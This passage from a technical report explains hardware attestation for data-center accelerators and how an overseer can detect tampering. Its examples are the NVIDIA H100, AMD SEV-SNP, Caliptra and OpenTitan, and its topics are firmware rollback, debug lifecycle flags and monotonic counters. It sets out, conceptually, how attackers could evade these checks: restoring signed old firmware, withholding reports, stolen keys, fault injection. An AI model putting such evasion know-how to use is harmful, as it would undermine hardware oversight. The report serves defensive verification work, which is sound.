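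A customer following NVIDIA's advice might never learn the cause. The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes mismatches to incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. Its advice is to reset the GPU, reload the driver and check again, then, if the problem remains, to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. The Python edition adds two innocent causes, developer mode and unsupported driver or VBIOS versions, and recommends finding a replacement if the failure persists with supported versions in production mode.

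This advice is reasonable for a customer who can rent another GPU but flawed for an overseer, because the machine's owner may be the suspect and a reset may remove whatever caused the mismatch. A host-level attacker who learned of the failure might also restore the original firmware before the second check. An overseer therefore has to treat the first failure as evidence even if the retry passes. How much weight to give it depends on how often such failures happen without tampering, which the section on false alarms discusses.

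### Records without a public meaning

Outsiders don't know what the index 9 record measures, which makes the case much harder to judge. The H100's manifests give the records generic numbered names that don't identify any component. The user called the problem a firmware mismatch, but the records cover configuration as well as firmware. If index 9 holds a hash of program code, the chip loaded different code after a reboot, which is alarming, but a change in a hash of settings could have an ordinary explanation.

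NVIDIA does publish this information for some of its other products. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains each record for the ConnectX-9 network card. Record 11 is a hash of the card's main firmware, record 12 is a hash of its hardware configuration, and record 14 gives the status of special debugging permissions. A technician who found a mismatch at record 11 would know to examine the firmware. (Record 9 is a security version number, but nothing suggests that the H100 uses the same numbering.)

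NVIDIA leaves the hashes of the network card's hardware configuration out of the card's reference file, so a verifier that relies on this file cannot check them. If NVIDIA had done the same with the H100's fuses, memory repairs would not have caused any failures, but unauthorized changes to the fuses would also have passed. It seems better for an overseer to keep the check and explain the records, because a few puzzling failures do less harm than missing unauthorized changes.

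The raw report may show which kind of measurement failed to match. The network card's records follow a format from the DMTF, an industry standards group, in which a code marks each value as firmware, firmware configuration or hardware configuration. NVIDIA's verifier for GPUs has an error message for measurements that don't follow the DMTF's specification, so the H100 probably uses the same codes. They wouldn't identify the particular piece of firmware or setting responsible. An overseer would need the raw report to see these codes, since the current claims don't even give the position of a mismatch.

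### Who can avoid a mismatch

An attacker who controls the host cannot get a clean report just by loading altered firmware onto the GPU. Secure boot should reject the firmware, and if it ran anyway, its hash would differ. But the attacker can alter anything the GPU doesn't measure, including the kernel driver, and can sometimes load a genuine old release, which the next section covers. To take over the GPU's firmware without causing a mismatch, the attacker would need to exploit a bug in code that NVIDIA has signed. An operator who runs the verifier could also give an overseer a false result, so the overseer should check the signed report independently.

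A board-level attacker who gets altered firmware past the signature check must also corrupt its measurement. For early firmware, the chip must still derive the correct attestation key, which depends on the measurement. On boards with the external security chip, two separate components authenticate the FSP's firmware, and the attacker would have to get past both. Altering the code after it is measured would avoid these obstacles, but the attacker would then have to defeat NVIDIA's lock.

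If an attacker changed the root of trust, the verifier could not detect the change from the keys and hashes. The Trusted Computing Group states that changes to the DICE engine do not affect the derived secret, because nothing measures the engine. In some designs the manufacturer can update the engine after sale, and the specification advises that such updates should not change the derived secret. To make such a change, an attacker would need control of the manufacturer's update process, or access to the chip during design or production.

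Anyone who holds the attestation key can sign a report with whatever hashes the verifier expects. According to the specification, if a device leaks the secret derived from its authorized firmware, someone else may be able to impersonate it. A stolen key may stop working when the manufacturer updates the early firmware, because the chip then derives a new attestation key and the old one no longer matches. An overseer who suspected a leak could require an update and then refuse certificates for the old firmware. This would not help if the attacker had copied the fused secret, because the attacker could then derive each new key as soon as the firmware for it came out.

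## Genuine but outdated firmware

Firmware that matches its reference value may still be an old release with a known security hole, and the manufacturer's signature on it stays valid after someone finds the hole. In a downgrade, or rollback, attack, an attacker puts such a release back on a chip and exploits the hole to run other code. Neither secure boot nor the comparison of measurements will catch the old release. The attacker only has to control where the chip loads its firmware from, which for much of an H100's firmware is the host.

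### Version strings, security versions and hashes

To detect a downgrade, a verifier must determine which release is newer and whether the difference matters for security. A version string such as 550.90.07 is the manufacturer's name for a release. A measurement is a hash that identifies the firmware's exact contents, but comparing two hashes doesn't show which release came later. A security version number (SVN) is a whole number that the manufacturer raises when a release fixes a vulnerability. Releases that differ only in features or speed can share an SVN.

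Version strings are a poor substitute for SVNs. A program that compares them as text, character by character, puts NVIDIA's driver 550.127.05 before the older 550.54.15. Manufacturers also tend to maintain several branches of a driver at once, so a release with a lower number may contain a fix that one with a higher number lacks. NVIDIA's claims list has version strings but no SVN, so an overseer of H100s would need a separate table of which releases have which security holes. Some other AI accelerators do have SVNs. Intel, for example, documents a secure-firmware procedure that owners of its Gaudi 3 need to follow when they raise the SVN.

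### How fuses block old firmware

A chip can refuse old firmware without a verifier's help if it stores the lowest acceptable SVN where nobody can reduce it. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, keeps this minimum in fuses. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware organization, publishes the design, and AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute to the specification. Version 1.0 came out in March 2024, after the H100 went on sale, so Caliptra is a guide to what later accelerators could report. The check works as follows:

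1. The manufacturer includes an SVN in each firmware release and signs the release.
2. When the chip starts, its boot ROM checks the signature.
3. The boot ROM reads the minimum from the fuses and, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies, requires the firmware's SVN to be at least as high. It refuses anything lower, even with a valid signature.
4. If a signed release calls for a higher minimum, the boot ROM burns more fuses. Only the boot ROM can do this, so an attacker who exploits a bug in later firmware cannot raise the minimum.
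5. The chip puts both the running SVN and the fused minimum into one of its certificates, where a verifier can read them.

The minimum version a chip accepts can be lower than the version it is running. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* gives the example of a release with an SVN of 10 and a minimum of 7, which would let the chip's owner go back to versions 7 to 9 if version 10 caused trouble. For Caliptra's own firmware, the current design automatically raises the minimum to match each new release. For other components, the signed release specifies the minimum separately.

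A fuse cannot be unburned, so the minimum SVN can never be lowered. If a release raises the minimum too far by mistake, the only remedy is a new release with an SVN at least that high. A used chip keeps its minimum when it is sold.

The supply of fuses is also finite, because each step up uses at least one. The base specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024) requires room for a minimum of at least 64 and describes raising it as something to do sparingly. One step a month would use up 64 steps in a little over five years. Other components may get far fewer: the sample configuration in the anti-rollback specification allots them eight bits each, enough for eight steps. A chip that runs out keeps enforcing its highest minimum but can no longer block the releases above it. (For comparison, NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, a guide to its small Jetson computers, allows 128 steps for one start-up component.)

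Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the check off. The anti-rollback specification reserves it for development and manufacturing, and warns manufacturers never to burn it on production devices. However, the base specification allows a vendor to disable the check if another root of trust on the same machine prevents rollback. A disabled check is therefore not proof of tampering, but the overseer should know about it before the chip enters service. On NVIDIA's Jetson computers, that component's minimum rises automatically only if the owner burns an opt-in fuse, which an honest owner may never have done.

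### One chip returns to version 6

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accelerators that report both numbers, as Caliptra does, and the operator can choose when to raise the minimum. In March, the manufacturer releases version 7 to fix a vulnerability in version 6. By May, all 1,000 chips report version 7. In June, one of them reports version 6, with a valid signature and the correct hash for that version.

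| Explanation | What the report would show | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone restored an old firmware image by accident, and nobody had raised the minimum | Running 6, minimum 6 or lower | The operator's deployment records |
| Authorized recovery after version 7 failed | Running 6, minimum 6 or lower | A notice sent before the change |
| Deliberate downgrade to exploit the hole | Running 6, minimum 6 or lower | An investigation of what has run on the machine since |
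| Replaced board | A different chip identifier | The manufacturer's repair record and the old board |
| Disabled check | The disable setting on, minimum counted as 0 | Factory records and the chip's earlier reports |
| Someone defeated the check | Running 6, minimum 7 | Examination of the chip |

The deliberate downgrade produces the same report as the accident and the authorized recovery. While the minimum remains at 6, the chip is working as designed, and the overseer has to rely on records that the operator mostly controls. Advance notice is more useful than a later explanation, because the operator has to commit to it before knowing whether anyone will detect the change.

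If the minimum is raised to 7, an intact chip with its check on would refuse to start version 6, so a report of version 6 with a minimum of 7 should be impossible. A fused minimum that drops from one report to the next would be just as suspicious. Faulty fuses could innocently cause such a drop, since a burned fuse is much more likely to read as unburned than the reverse. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each bit three times and counting it as burned if any copy reads that way, which makes this error unlikely.

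If someone exploited the vulnerability in June, they may already have copied secrets from the chip, and reinstalling version 7 would not undo that.

Periodic checks can also miss a brief downgrade. Caliptra allows firmware updates without a restart and keeps a cumulative hash of every firmware version since the last full power-up. The chip signs this hash, and the host supplies a log of the versions. The verifier recomputes the hash from the log, so the host cannot omit a version without causing a mismatch. But the hash resets at each full power-up, so a verifier would miss a downgrade if it did not request a report between the downgrade and the next full power-up.

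### AMD's versioned reports

AMD's server processors, for example, tie their version number to their signing key. Their SEV-SNP feature protects a customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes four version fields in each signed report. Each field holds the SVNs of several pieces of firmware and of the processor's microcode, its low-level internal instructions.

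- The current version is the one that is running.
- The committed version is the minimum below which the processor will not go back.
- The reported version is the one that the processor uses to derive its signing key.
- The launch version is the one that was running when the customer's virtual machine started.

The reported version can't exceed the committed version, which can't exceed the current one. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the host can set the reported version and decides when to commit new firmware. AMD lets the host report a lower version so that customers have time to prepare for an update. A low reported version is therefore weak evidence of old firmware, and Powell suggests checking the committed version to see whether the processor has the necessary fixes.

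AMD's signing key is tied to the firmware version, which limits an attacker's ability to report old firmware as newer. AMD adopted this design because its earlier processors signed with one permanent key and recorded the version only as a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit it to extract the key, and then sign reports stating any version (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*).

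The newer processors start from a secret root seed and hash it repeatedly. In simplified form, for one piece of firmware with versions from 0 to 255:

K₂₅₅ = root seed, and Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ)

H is again a hash function, and Kₙ is the secret from which version n derives its key. Firmware at version 7 receives K₇, the result of 248 hashes. One more hash gives K₆, so version 7 can also sign as version 6. Firmware at version 6 would have to reverse the hash to find K₇, which is infeasible. A valid signature for version 7 therefore shows that the firmware is at least version 7, provided that the root seed is still secret. Caliptra derives a similar ladder of secrets.

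Shen and Qin discuss keys based on firmware measurements, like the H100's, as a possible remedy for AMD. Altered firmware could not then obtain the right key by claiming a high version number. But AMD could no longer report an older version or publish several releases under one SVN.

### Fixes that customers had to look for

In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw that Google researchers had found in how its processors check microcode signatures. Someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and defeat the protection of a customer's virtual machine. AMD supplied new microcode and firmware, and told customers to confirm the fix in their attestation reports. The relevant SVN had to be at least 24 on Milan processors and at least 23 on the next generation, Genoa. A customer whose verifier still accepted lower numbers would have kept trusting vulnerable servers on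 the basis of genuine reports.

Google gave the same advice on the oss-sec mailing list, where a reader then raised the case of an attacker who already controls the hypervisor. AMD's defense against such an attacker is the versioned key. The attacker can lower the reported version, but old firmware can't compute the key for version 24.

A server that already had the fix could also fail the threshold. A Red Hat bug report describes a machine with the new firmware whose platform version was 24 but whose reported version was 23. A host that had installed the firmware but not yet committed it would show these numbers, although the report doesn't establish the cause. A verifier that checked only the reported version would have rejected the machine as outdated.

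AMD now routinely publishes such thresholds for at least some flaws. The table of fixes in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the version value that customers should look for in a report.

Version numbers do not always show whether a fix is installed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor, which signs the reports. AMD released the fixes in November and December 2025, but on Milan it did not raise the boot loader's security version number (SVN), so customers have to check a separate bit in the report's platform information. For an earlier memory flaw, AMD used both firmware versions and status information in the report to show the fix, according to its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*.

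A status bit that reports a fix is weaker evidence than a security version number (SVN) used to derive the signing key. If a fix doesn't raise any SVN, the fixed and unfixed firmware derive the same signing key. Someone who took over the unfixed firmware could then presumably set the bit and sign the report. An overseer should therefore ask manufacturers to raise the SVN whenever they fix a flaw in the part of the chip that signs.

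### Withdrawing reference values

A verifier can also reject an old release by removing its measurements from the list of accepted values. The chip may still run the release, but its reports will then fail verification. Unlike burning a fuse, this is reversible and needs no access to the chip. An overseer could do it with a private list, without waiting for the manufacturer.

NVIDIA can withdraw a firmware release for everyone who uses its verifiers by revoking the certificate behind the release's manifest. The certificate status in version 3.0 of the claims list would show the revocation. Version 2.0 combines the certificate checks into one true-or-false result, so a recipient could not distinguish a withdrawn release from one whose certificate had expired. There is also a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has put on hold, which ordinarily means a suspension that the issuer can lift.

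The verifier's query to NVIDIA's status service includes its own nonce, so nobody can make a withdrawn manifest look valid by replaying an old answer. Version 3.0 records whether the nonce in the answer matched.

Revocation can make GPUs fail attestation even though nothing on them has changed. If 500 GPUs pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday with the same driver and VBIOS versions, and the manifest's status has changed from valid to revoked, the likely explanation is that NVIDIA withdrew the release, not that someone tampered with the chips. The claims do not include the date of a revocation, so an overseer needs to keep earlier results to see the change. Revoking a certificate that covers several manifests would withdraw them all, so the number of releases affected would depend on how NVIDIA assigns its certificates.

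### Do strict version rules punish honest operators?

An operator cannot always install a fix on the day a flaw becomes public. AMD sent its microcode fixes for Milan and Genoa to server manufacturers in mid-December 2024, about seven weeks before the disclosure. Operators then had to get an updated BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) from their manufacturer and restart their machines. AMD gave April 2025 as a target date for the newer EPYC 9005 processors. According to Ubuntu, the Linux kernel also needed patches to support the new microcode format and avoid instability during the update. A rule that required the fix from the day of disclosure could have excluded operators who had done nothing wrong.

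Restarts are costly for a company with thousands of accelerators in one training run, and a new release may have faults of its own. Strict rules also give the manufacturer considerable power. If NVIDIA withdrew a manifest by mistake or under political pressure, data centers in another country could suddenly fail their checks.

But a long grace period also gives attackers more time, and an operator who wanted to keep a useful security hole open could always claim technical difficulties. It is better to treat a chip that has not yet updated differently from one that has gone back to an older version. An overseer could publish a deadline for updating to version 7, extend it if the manufacturer is late, and record version 6 as allowed but outdated until then. If a chip that has already reported version 7 returns to version 6 without notice, the overseer should question the operator at once, because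 a missing update cannot explain the change. The operator can raise the fused minimum once version 7 has proved stable. This approach leaves the hole open until the deadline, so the overseer should give less weight to clean reports from version 6 in the meantime.

### Who can misstate a version

A host-level attacker should be able to make an AMD processor's signed report understate the firmware version, but not overstate it. An attacker who installs a genuine old release doesn't need to misstate the version, and only the minimum version fused into the chip or the verifier's own rules can stop the attack.

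This can fail on Milan, where Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using software alone, with administrator control of the host and the ability to change the firmware stored on the server's motherboard. Anyone with that seed can sign a report for any version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so raising the required version does not protect an affected processor. The experiments cover only Milan, and AMD's later generations may protect the seed better. According to Tom's Hardware, *Fabricked*, a software attack from researchers at ETH Zurich, also let a malicious host forge AMD's attestation reports.

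A board-level attacker may disrupt the comparison between the firmware's SVN and the fused minimum. Shen and Qin cite earlier work in which researchers used power-supply faults to make AMD's security processor accept altered firmware that claimed the highest possible SVN. This gave them the secrets behind the signing keys on several generations of processor. A root-of-trust attacker can skip the comparison and report any version.

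The firmware versions that a key holder can claim depend on the key. On AMD's design, someone with the secret for version 7 can sign reports for version 7 and below, so a verifier that requires version 8 will reject them. A stolen H100 attestation key is tied to the early firmware that produced it, but the report also covers code loaded later, and the thief could misstate that code's version.

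## Flags that show debugging or laboratory access

A chip can run current firmware with the right hashes while someone reads its memory through a debug port. Chips have these ports so that engineers can find out why a design doesn't work. The usual one is JTAG, a standard hardware interface that lets an engineer stop a processor, inspect its memory and change what it does next. Factories also need deeper access for testing. In scan mode, a tester can read and overwrite a chip's internal storage cells. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, which documents an open-source root of trust, this could expose secrets or make the chip behave as if it were in a different operating mode.

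### Life stages from factory test to scrap

Manufacturers close these ports before a chip enters service by moving it through life stages recorded in fuses. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* lists these stages. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) explains that Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller with some changes. Caliptra has a manufacturing stage in place of OpenTitan's DEV stage.

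| Stage | Purpose | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | Nothing except a move to testing |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Debugging, test functions and a back door to stored memory |
| TEST_LOCKED | Protection of unfinished chips in transit | Nothing until someone supplies a secret token |
| DEV | Software development | Debugging |
| PROD | Normal service | Nothing |
| PROD_END | Normal service, with no later move to RMA | Nothing |
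| RMA | Diagnosis by the manufacturer | The same as factory testing |
| SCRAP | End of life | Nothing, and the processor no longer runs |

RMA stands for "return material authorization", the paperwork for sending back a faulty product. Moving a chip from PROD to RMA requires a token that is unique to that chip and controlled by the manufacturer. The hardware erases the owner's stored data before the move, and the chip can never return to PROD.

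A chip can only move forward through its lifecycle stages, so an intact chip that reported PROD last month cannot report TEST_UNLOCKED today. A chip in the RMA stage should be with the manufacturer or on its way to scrap, so an overseer would want to know why it is in a data center. DEV is less alarming if the chip has always reported it, since the operator may have bought or borrowed a development board.

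An OpenTitan chip in a test stage should not be able to produce a validly signed report. The factory cannot install the chip's root secrets until testing is over, and without them the chip has no genuine identity to sign with. If such a report appears, either the reported stage is wrong or someone is using the key outside its chip.

OpenTitan also limits guessing. The chip allows a total of 24 attempts to change stage, and counts each one before it checks the token. After any attempt, successful or not, the chip stops working until it restarts. Software can read the count, so a designer could add it to the signed report. A count that rose from 4 to 9 while the stage stayed at PROD would suggest that someone had been trying tokens.

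### Unlocking a chip in service

OpenTitan offers no temporary way to debug a production chip. Its designers judged the feature too dangerous, because an outsider could take over the chip without the processor being aware of it. Data-center chips are expensive, though, and a manufacturer may want to diagnose one without ending its working life. Caliptra therefore allows an authorized unlock:

1. Someone sets a dedicated pin before the root of trust starts. Software cannot substitute for this step.
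2. The hardware erases the device secrets from its working registers before it opens any debug interface.
3. The person requests a level of access. The default design has eight levels, each with its own authorized keys.
4. The chip replies with its identifier and a nonce.
5. Whoever holds the private keys for that level signs the reply twice, once with a conventional algorithm and once with an algorithm meant to resist quantum computers.
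6. The chip compares the public keys with a hash from its fuses, checks both signatures and opens the requested level.

One passage in the specification describes the secrets as irreversibly destroyed, while others describe the erasure as temporary. Temporary erasure fits better with secrets that remain in fuses.

A stolen OpenTitan RMA token unlocks one chip, but a stolen Caliptra debug-signing key could unlock every chip whose fuses contain the matching hash. The thief would still need access to the pin on each of those chips.

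### Flags and modes in the certificates

Several standards specify how a chip can report all this. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) defines a set of operational flags. The current text is a public-review draft from July 2026, and it warns readers not to design products from it. As with hashes, each start-up stage determines the flags for the next one. The flags have these meanings:

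- "notConfigured": the firmware's environment is not set up for normal operation.
- "notSecure": it is insecure.
- "recovery": it is recovering, for example from a failure.
- "debug": someone can debug it.
- "notReplayProtected": it is vulnerable to replay attacks.
- "notIntegrityProtected": unauthorized updates could modify it.
- "notRuntimeMeasured": nothing measures it after it loads into memory.
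- "notImmutable": it can change.
- "notTcb": the measurements do not describe a trusted computing base, meaning the components on which security depends.

A tenth bit only fixes the length of the field. A set "debug" flag means that debugging is possible, but it does not prove that anyone connected a debugger. The "notRuntimeMeasured" flag would help determine whether the H100 hashes its firmware again after loading it, which NVIDIA's documents do not settle.

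A debug flag of 0 can mean that debug mode is off or that its state is unknown. To distinguish the two, the draft adds a mask with one bit for each flag. If the mask bit for "debug" is 1 and the flag is 0, the chip is reporting that debug mode is off. If the mask bit is 0, the debug state is unknown and the verifier must ignore the flag. A verifier that reads only the flags could record an unknown state as a safe one. If the chip sends flags without a mask, the verifier treats every flag as meaningful.

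Google's *Open Profile for DICE* uses a single mode number instead. Mode 0 is Not Configured, 1 is Normal, 2 is Debug and 3 is Recovery. Normal means the device is operating under a secure configuration, which may include closing debug ports and trusting no development keys to sign firmware. Debug means at least one condition for Normal is not met and the device is not secure. A chip can therefore report Debug with every port closed, for instance because it still accepts firmware signed with a development key. An optional configuration field has a separate byte for open debug ports, but each manufacturer decides which bit stands for which port.

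### What "disabled" means

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published by the IETF as RFC 9711, has the most precise vocabulary for debugging. Its "dbgstat" claim has five values, and each value from 2 upward includes the guarantees of the value below it.

| Value | Name | What it states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enabled | At least one debug facility is on, possibly only the manufacturer's diagnostics | Whether anyone has used it |
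| 1 | Disabled | All facilities are off now | Any earlier or later debugging |
| 2 | Disabled since boot | All have been off since the chip last started | Debugging before that start, or later |
| 3 | Disabled permanently | In addition, only the named manufacturer can turn any of them on | Debugging before that start, or later by the manufacturer |
| 4 | Disabled fully and permanently | Nobody can turn any of them on again | Debugging before the facilities closed for good |

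A customer about to send data to a rented GPU cares most about the present and the next few hours, but an overseer also needs to know about last month. "Disabled" gives no information about the past, and "disabled since boot" covers only the current session. The standard has a separate claim for uptime, the number of seconds since the chip started, which would show how long that session is. If a chip reports "disabled since boot" on June 1 with an uptime of 864,000 seconds, or ten days, the report covers the period from May 22. If the previous report came on May 20, someone could have debugged the chip in the two days before the restart.

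"Disabled permanently" exempts the manufacturer, so an overseer who distrusts the manufacturer, or the government with power over it, should treat a chip reporting this value as one the manufacturer can still debug. The same stage name can also mean different things in different designs. In OpenTitan, PROD_END closes the only route to debugging, which would seem to justify value 4. In Caliptra, PROD_END rules out the RMA stage but still permits the authorized unlock.

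NVIDIA also calls its claim "dbgstat" but allows only "enabled" and "disabled". In the standard's terms, a reader can take "disabled" only as value 1, the weakest of the four "disabled" values. The GPU may meet the conditions for value 3, but the claim does not establish this. A GPU that someone debugged yesterday would return the same word as one that nobody has opened since it left the factory. The claims list has no life stage or uptime claim to make up for this.

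A single debug status may also not cover the whole device. The IETF standard treats the parts of a complex device as submodules and forbids a verifier from assuming that debugging is off in one because it is off in another. An accelerator with separate management and compute processors would need to report the status of each. The standard also lets manufacturers add more detailed claims of their own to the common one, so NVIDIA could report more within the same format.

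### Debugged chips that appear under a new identity

A verifier may never see a debug flag attached to a chip it knows, because many designs mix the mode into the chip's keys. In Google's profile, the secret behind the next certificate is, in simplified form:

attestation secret = KDF(device secret, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden input))

KDF is a key derivation function that replaces the outer hash in the basic DICE formula. The authority identifies whose signatures the device trusts, and the hidden input is an optional value that does not appear in the certificate. Changing the mode from 1 to 2 changes the secret and the key pair made from it, even if the code is identical. A second secret, used to encrypt stored data, depends on the authority, mode and hidden input but not on the code, so the data stays readable after a firmware update but not after a switch to debug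 mode.

The verifier can still recognize the chip under this profile because a key derived from the unchanged device secret signs the new certificate. The certificate also lists the mode, so the overseer would see a new attestation key that belongs to a known chip in mode 2.

OpenTitan makes recognition harder because its key manager uses the life stage as an input, so each group of stages has its own family of keys. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists separate values for testing, development, production and RMA, with PROD and PROD_END sharing one. A chip moved to RMA can no longer derive its production keys. This stops the manufacturer from opening a customer's chip and then impersonating it, but a verifier would not recognize the chip either.

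Caliptra erases the device secret and mixes the security state into a later key. CHIPS Alliance specifies a "debug" flag for one of the chip's certificates, but without the device secret the chip should not be able to link that certificate to its usual identity. The Trusted Computing Group's draft also permits a harsher response, in which the earlier start-up stage withholds the derived secret and the later stage gets an error, so the chip has nothing to sign with.

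An overseer with 1,000 registered chips might therefore receive 999 good reports and one whose certificate does not chain to a trusted root, or just 999 reports. A verifier that rejects bad certificates before reading further will miss the debug flag. NVIDIA's verifier checks certificates first, so a GPU that changed identity under debugging would fail before anyone saw "dbgstat". NVIDIA has not published whether its GPUs change identity in this way. The overseer should keep rejected certificates and compare when they appeared with when a known chip stopped reporting.

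### Restarts, repairs and empty fields

A Caliptra chip's signed report does not show debugging that took place before the last cold boot (a start from complete loss of power), unless the designer has added a count of unlocks that survives a restart. After a manufacturer's engineer debugs the chip, it can close its debug port only through a cold boot. It then loads its secrets from the fuses again, so its next report has the old identity, the right hashes and an unset debug flag. A debug status of "disabled since boot" would also be true.

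Other records may help reveal an unlock, since the chip will have missed any report due that afternoon. Each unlock also needs a new signature over the chip's identifier, so a complete log from the holder of the debug keys would list every chip unlocked this way. The log is only as reliable as the company that keeps it. OpenTitan avoids the problem by making full debugging irreversible, which suits an overseer better but means the owner loses a chip each time.

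A genuine repair can look odd because the accelerator may come back with a different identifier. Suppose an operator explains a month of silence by saying that an accelerator went back to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer only replaced a faulty power component, the same chip can return with the same identifier. If the manufacturer moved the chip to the RMA stage, the returned board should contain a different chip with a different identifier. An intact chip cannot go from the RMA stage back to production mode, even if the operator claims that this happened during the repair.

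Caliptra's flags do not distinguish the RMA stage well from an authorized unlock. CHIPS Alliance maps both to the same internal state, production debug, and the certificate flag depends on that state. A cold boot without the debug pin set should tell them apart, since it would end the temporary unlock but not the RMA stage.

The debug field can also come back empty, as it did in the index 9 case. NVIDIA's list doesn't define an empty value. The IETF treats a missing claim as "not reported", which is not evidence that debugging is off. An innocent explanation is that the verifier stops filling in fields once the measurements fail to match, but that is a guess. The overseer should record the state as unknown and ask for the raw signed report. If a policy accepted empty fields, an operator who runs the verifier could exploit it simply by leaving the field out of the results. An empty field is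 more suspicious if the same chip, with the same verifier version, has always filled it before.

### Who can keep the flag clear

A host-level attacker cannot alter the flag in a signed report but can withhold reports while the port is open. On Caliptra, that attacker also lacks the physical access needed to set the pin. A board-level attacker has that access but still needs either a signature from the holder of the debug keys or a way to interfere with the circuit that reads the security state. CHIPS Alliance lists such interference as a threat and recommends monitoring the chip's environment. As with hashes, a root-of-trust attacker or a key holder can report whatever debug state the verifier expects.

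The flag also depends on the company that builds Caliptra into a larger chip. Caliptra gets its security state from the surrounding chip, and the specification requires that company to put Caliptra in an insecure state whenever the rest of the chip enters debugging. If the designers did not connect a port to this mechanism, by mistake or deliberately, someone could use that port while the flag stayed clear.

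### Laboratory access without the debug port

Much laboratory work does not use the debug port. CHIPS Alliance's threat model includes attackers who infer a chip's secrets by measuring its power use, electromagnetic emissions, temperature, sound or timing. These measurements are passive, so the chip remains in production mode and correctly reports that debugging is off. Fault injection can change what the chip does without opening the port. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel signing key with equipment outside the processor.

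An attacker can also remove the chip's package and study the circuits with an electron microscope, or cut and rewire them with a focused ion beam. CHIPS Alliance puts these attacks outside Caliptra's threat model. It puts fault injection and power analysis inside the model, but strongly recommends countermeasures rather than requiring them. Two accelerators could therefore contain the same Caliptra design and report the same debug status, yet differ greatly in how well they resist laboratory attacks.

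## Counters and gaps in the record

A temporary debug unlock or a brief downgrade can end before the next report, and the chip then reports the same state as before. A monotonic counter can preserve some trace of what happened in between. It is a number stored in the device that can only go up and that survives a loss of power. If the chip includes the current value in each signed report, a verifier can put the reports in order and notice when one is missing.

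NVIDIA's claims list contains no such number, so the designs below come from other hardware. A counter can expose four irregularities:

- A skipped value: report 45 follows report 43.
- A repeated value: a verifier receives two different reports numbered 43.
- A decrease: report 30 arrives after report 45.
- Two histories with the same value: one verifier holds a report 44 with one firmware hash, and another verifier holds a report 44 with a different hash.

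Tampering is hardest to notice when different verifiers receive different histories, because each verifier's own record looks complete. Computer scientists call making conflicting statements to different parties equivocation. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) describes a small device to prevent it, made of little more than a counter and a signing key. Each statement the device signs contains the counter's old value, its new value and a hash of a message. The device never lowers the counter, so two new messages can never share a value.

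In an example from Levin's conference talk, a statement containing 34, 36 and some data moves the counter from 34 to 36 and ties the data to that step. A verifier then sends a nonce, and the device signs 36, 36 and the nonce. The two numbers are equal, so the counter has not moved. Because the nonce is fresh, the verifier knows that no statement beyond 36 existed when it sent the request.

### A missing report

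Suppose an accelerator numbers its daily reports in this way, and the verifier receives the following:

| Date | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 40 | 41 |
| June 2 | 41 | 42 |
| June 3 | 42 | 43 |
| June 5 | 44 | 45 |
| June 6 | 45 | 46 |

Nothing arrived on June 4. The old value in the June 5 report is 44, so the chip had already signed a report with that number. If the old value had been 43, the counter would have gone from 43 to 45, and no report 44 would exist.

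If report 44 is missing from the sequence, the verifier can't tell why from the numbers alone. The network may have dropped it, or the host may have discarded it. Power may have failed after the counter advanced but before the host saved the report. The chip may also have signed report 44 for someone else, such as a customer running a separate check. Levin and colleagues' device avoids this last problem by keeping a separate counter for each use. It identifies each new counter with a value from a master counter, which also only goes up, so nobody can delete a counter and recreate it at zero under the same name.

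The same jump from 43 to 45 has a different meaning if the counter counts something else:

| What the counter counts | The same value twice | 43, then 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Wrong, unless the second is a copy of the first | A report exists that the verifier has not received |
| Boots | Normal: the chip has stayed on | The chip started twice, and the verifier has no report from the session in between |
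| State changes | Normal: nothing has changed | Two changes took place, and the verifier saw at most the result of the second |

A count of state changes would be especially useful for detecting tampering that someone later reverses. If a chip went from firmware version 7 to version 6 and back between two reports, both reports would show version 7, but the count would have risen by two.

The designer also has to decide what to sign along with the number. Levin and colleagues give an example from file sharing, where a user might want to hide which pieces of a file it has received. The user gets a piece from Alice and reports having one piece, Alice's. It then gets pieces from Bob and Charlie, and tells both that it has two pieces, Bob's and Charlie's. Each number appears with only one list, but Bob and Charlie never learn of Alice's piece. The remedy is to include the latest piece in every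 statement. An accelerator's report should similarly describe the latest change as well as the current state.

A host-level attacker can withhold report 44 but cannot renumber report 45 to hide the gap, because the chip's signature covers the number. Numbering also makes a copied attestation key harder to use. If an attacker with the copied key signs a clean report 47 while the real chip is still in service, the chip's next report will also be number 47. Receiving both reports would show the verifier that either two parties can sign or the counter has failed. To avoid sending a duplicate number, the attacker must keep all later reports from the real chip from reaching the verifier, which requires control of the host as well as the key.

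### Restoring old data

If a device stores its counter and other records outside the chip, someone may be able to copy them and put the copy back later, which erases the records made in between. This is called a state rollback. Unlike a downgrade, it can happen even when the firmware is up to date. Encryption and signatures don't prevent it, because the old copy was genuine when the device wrote it.

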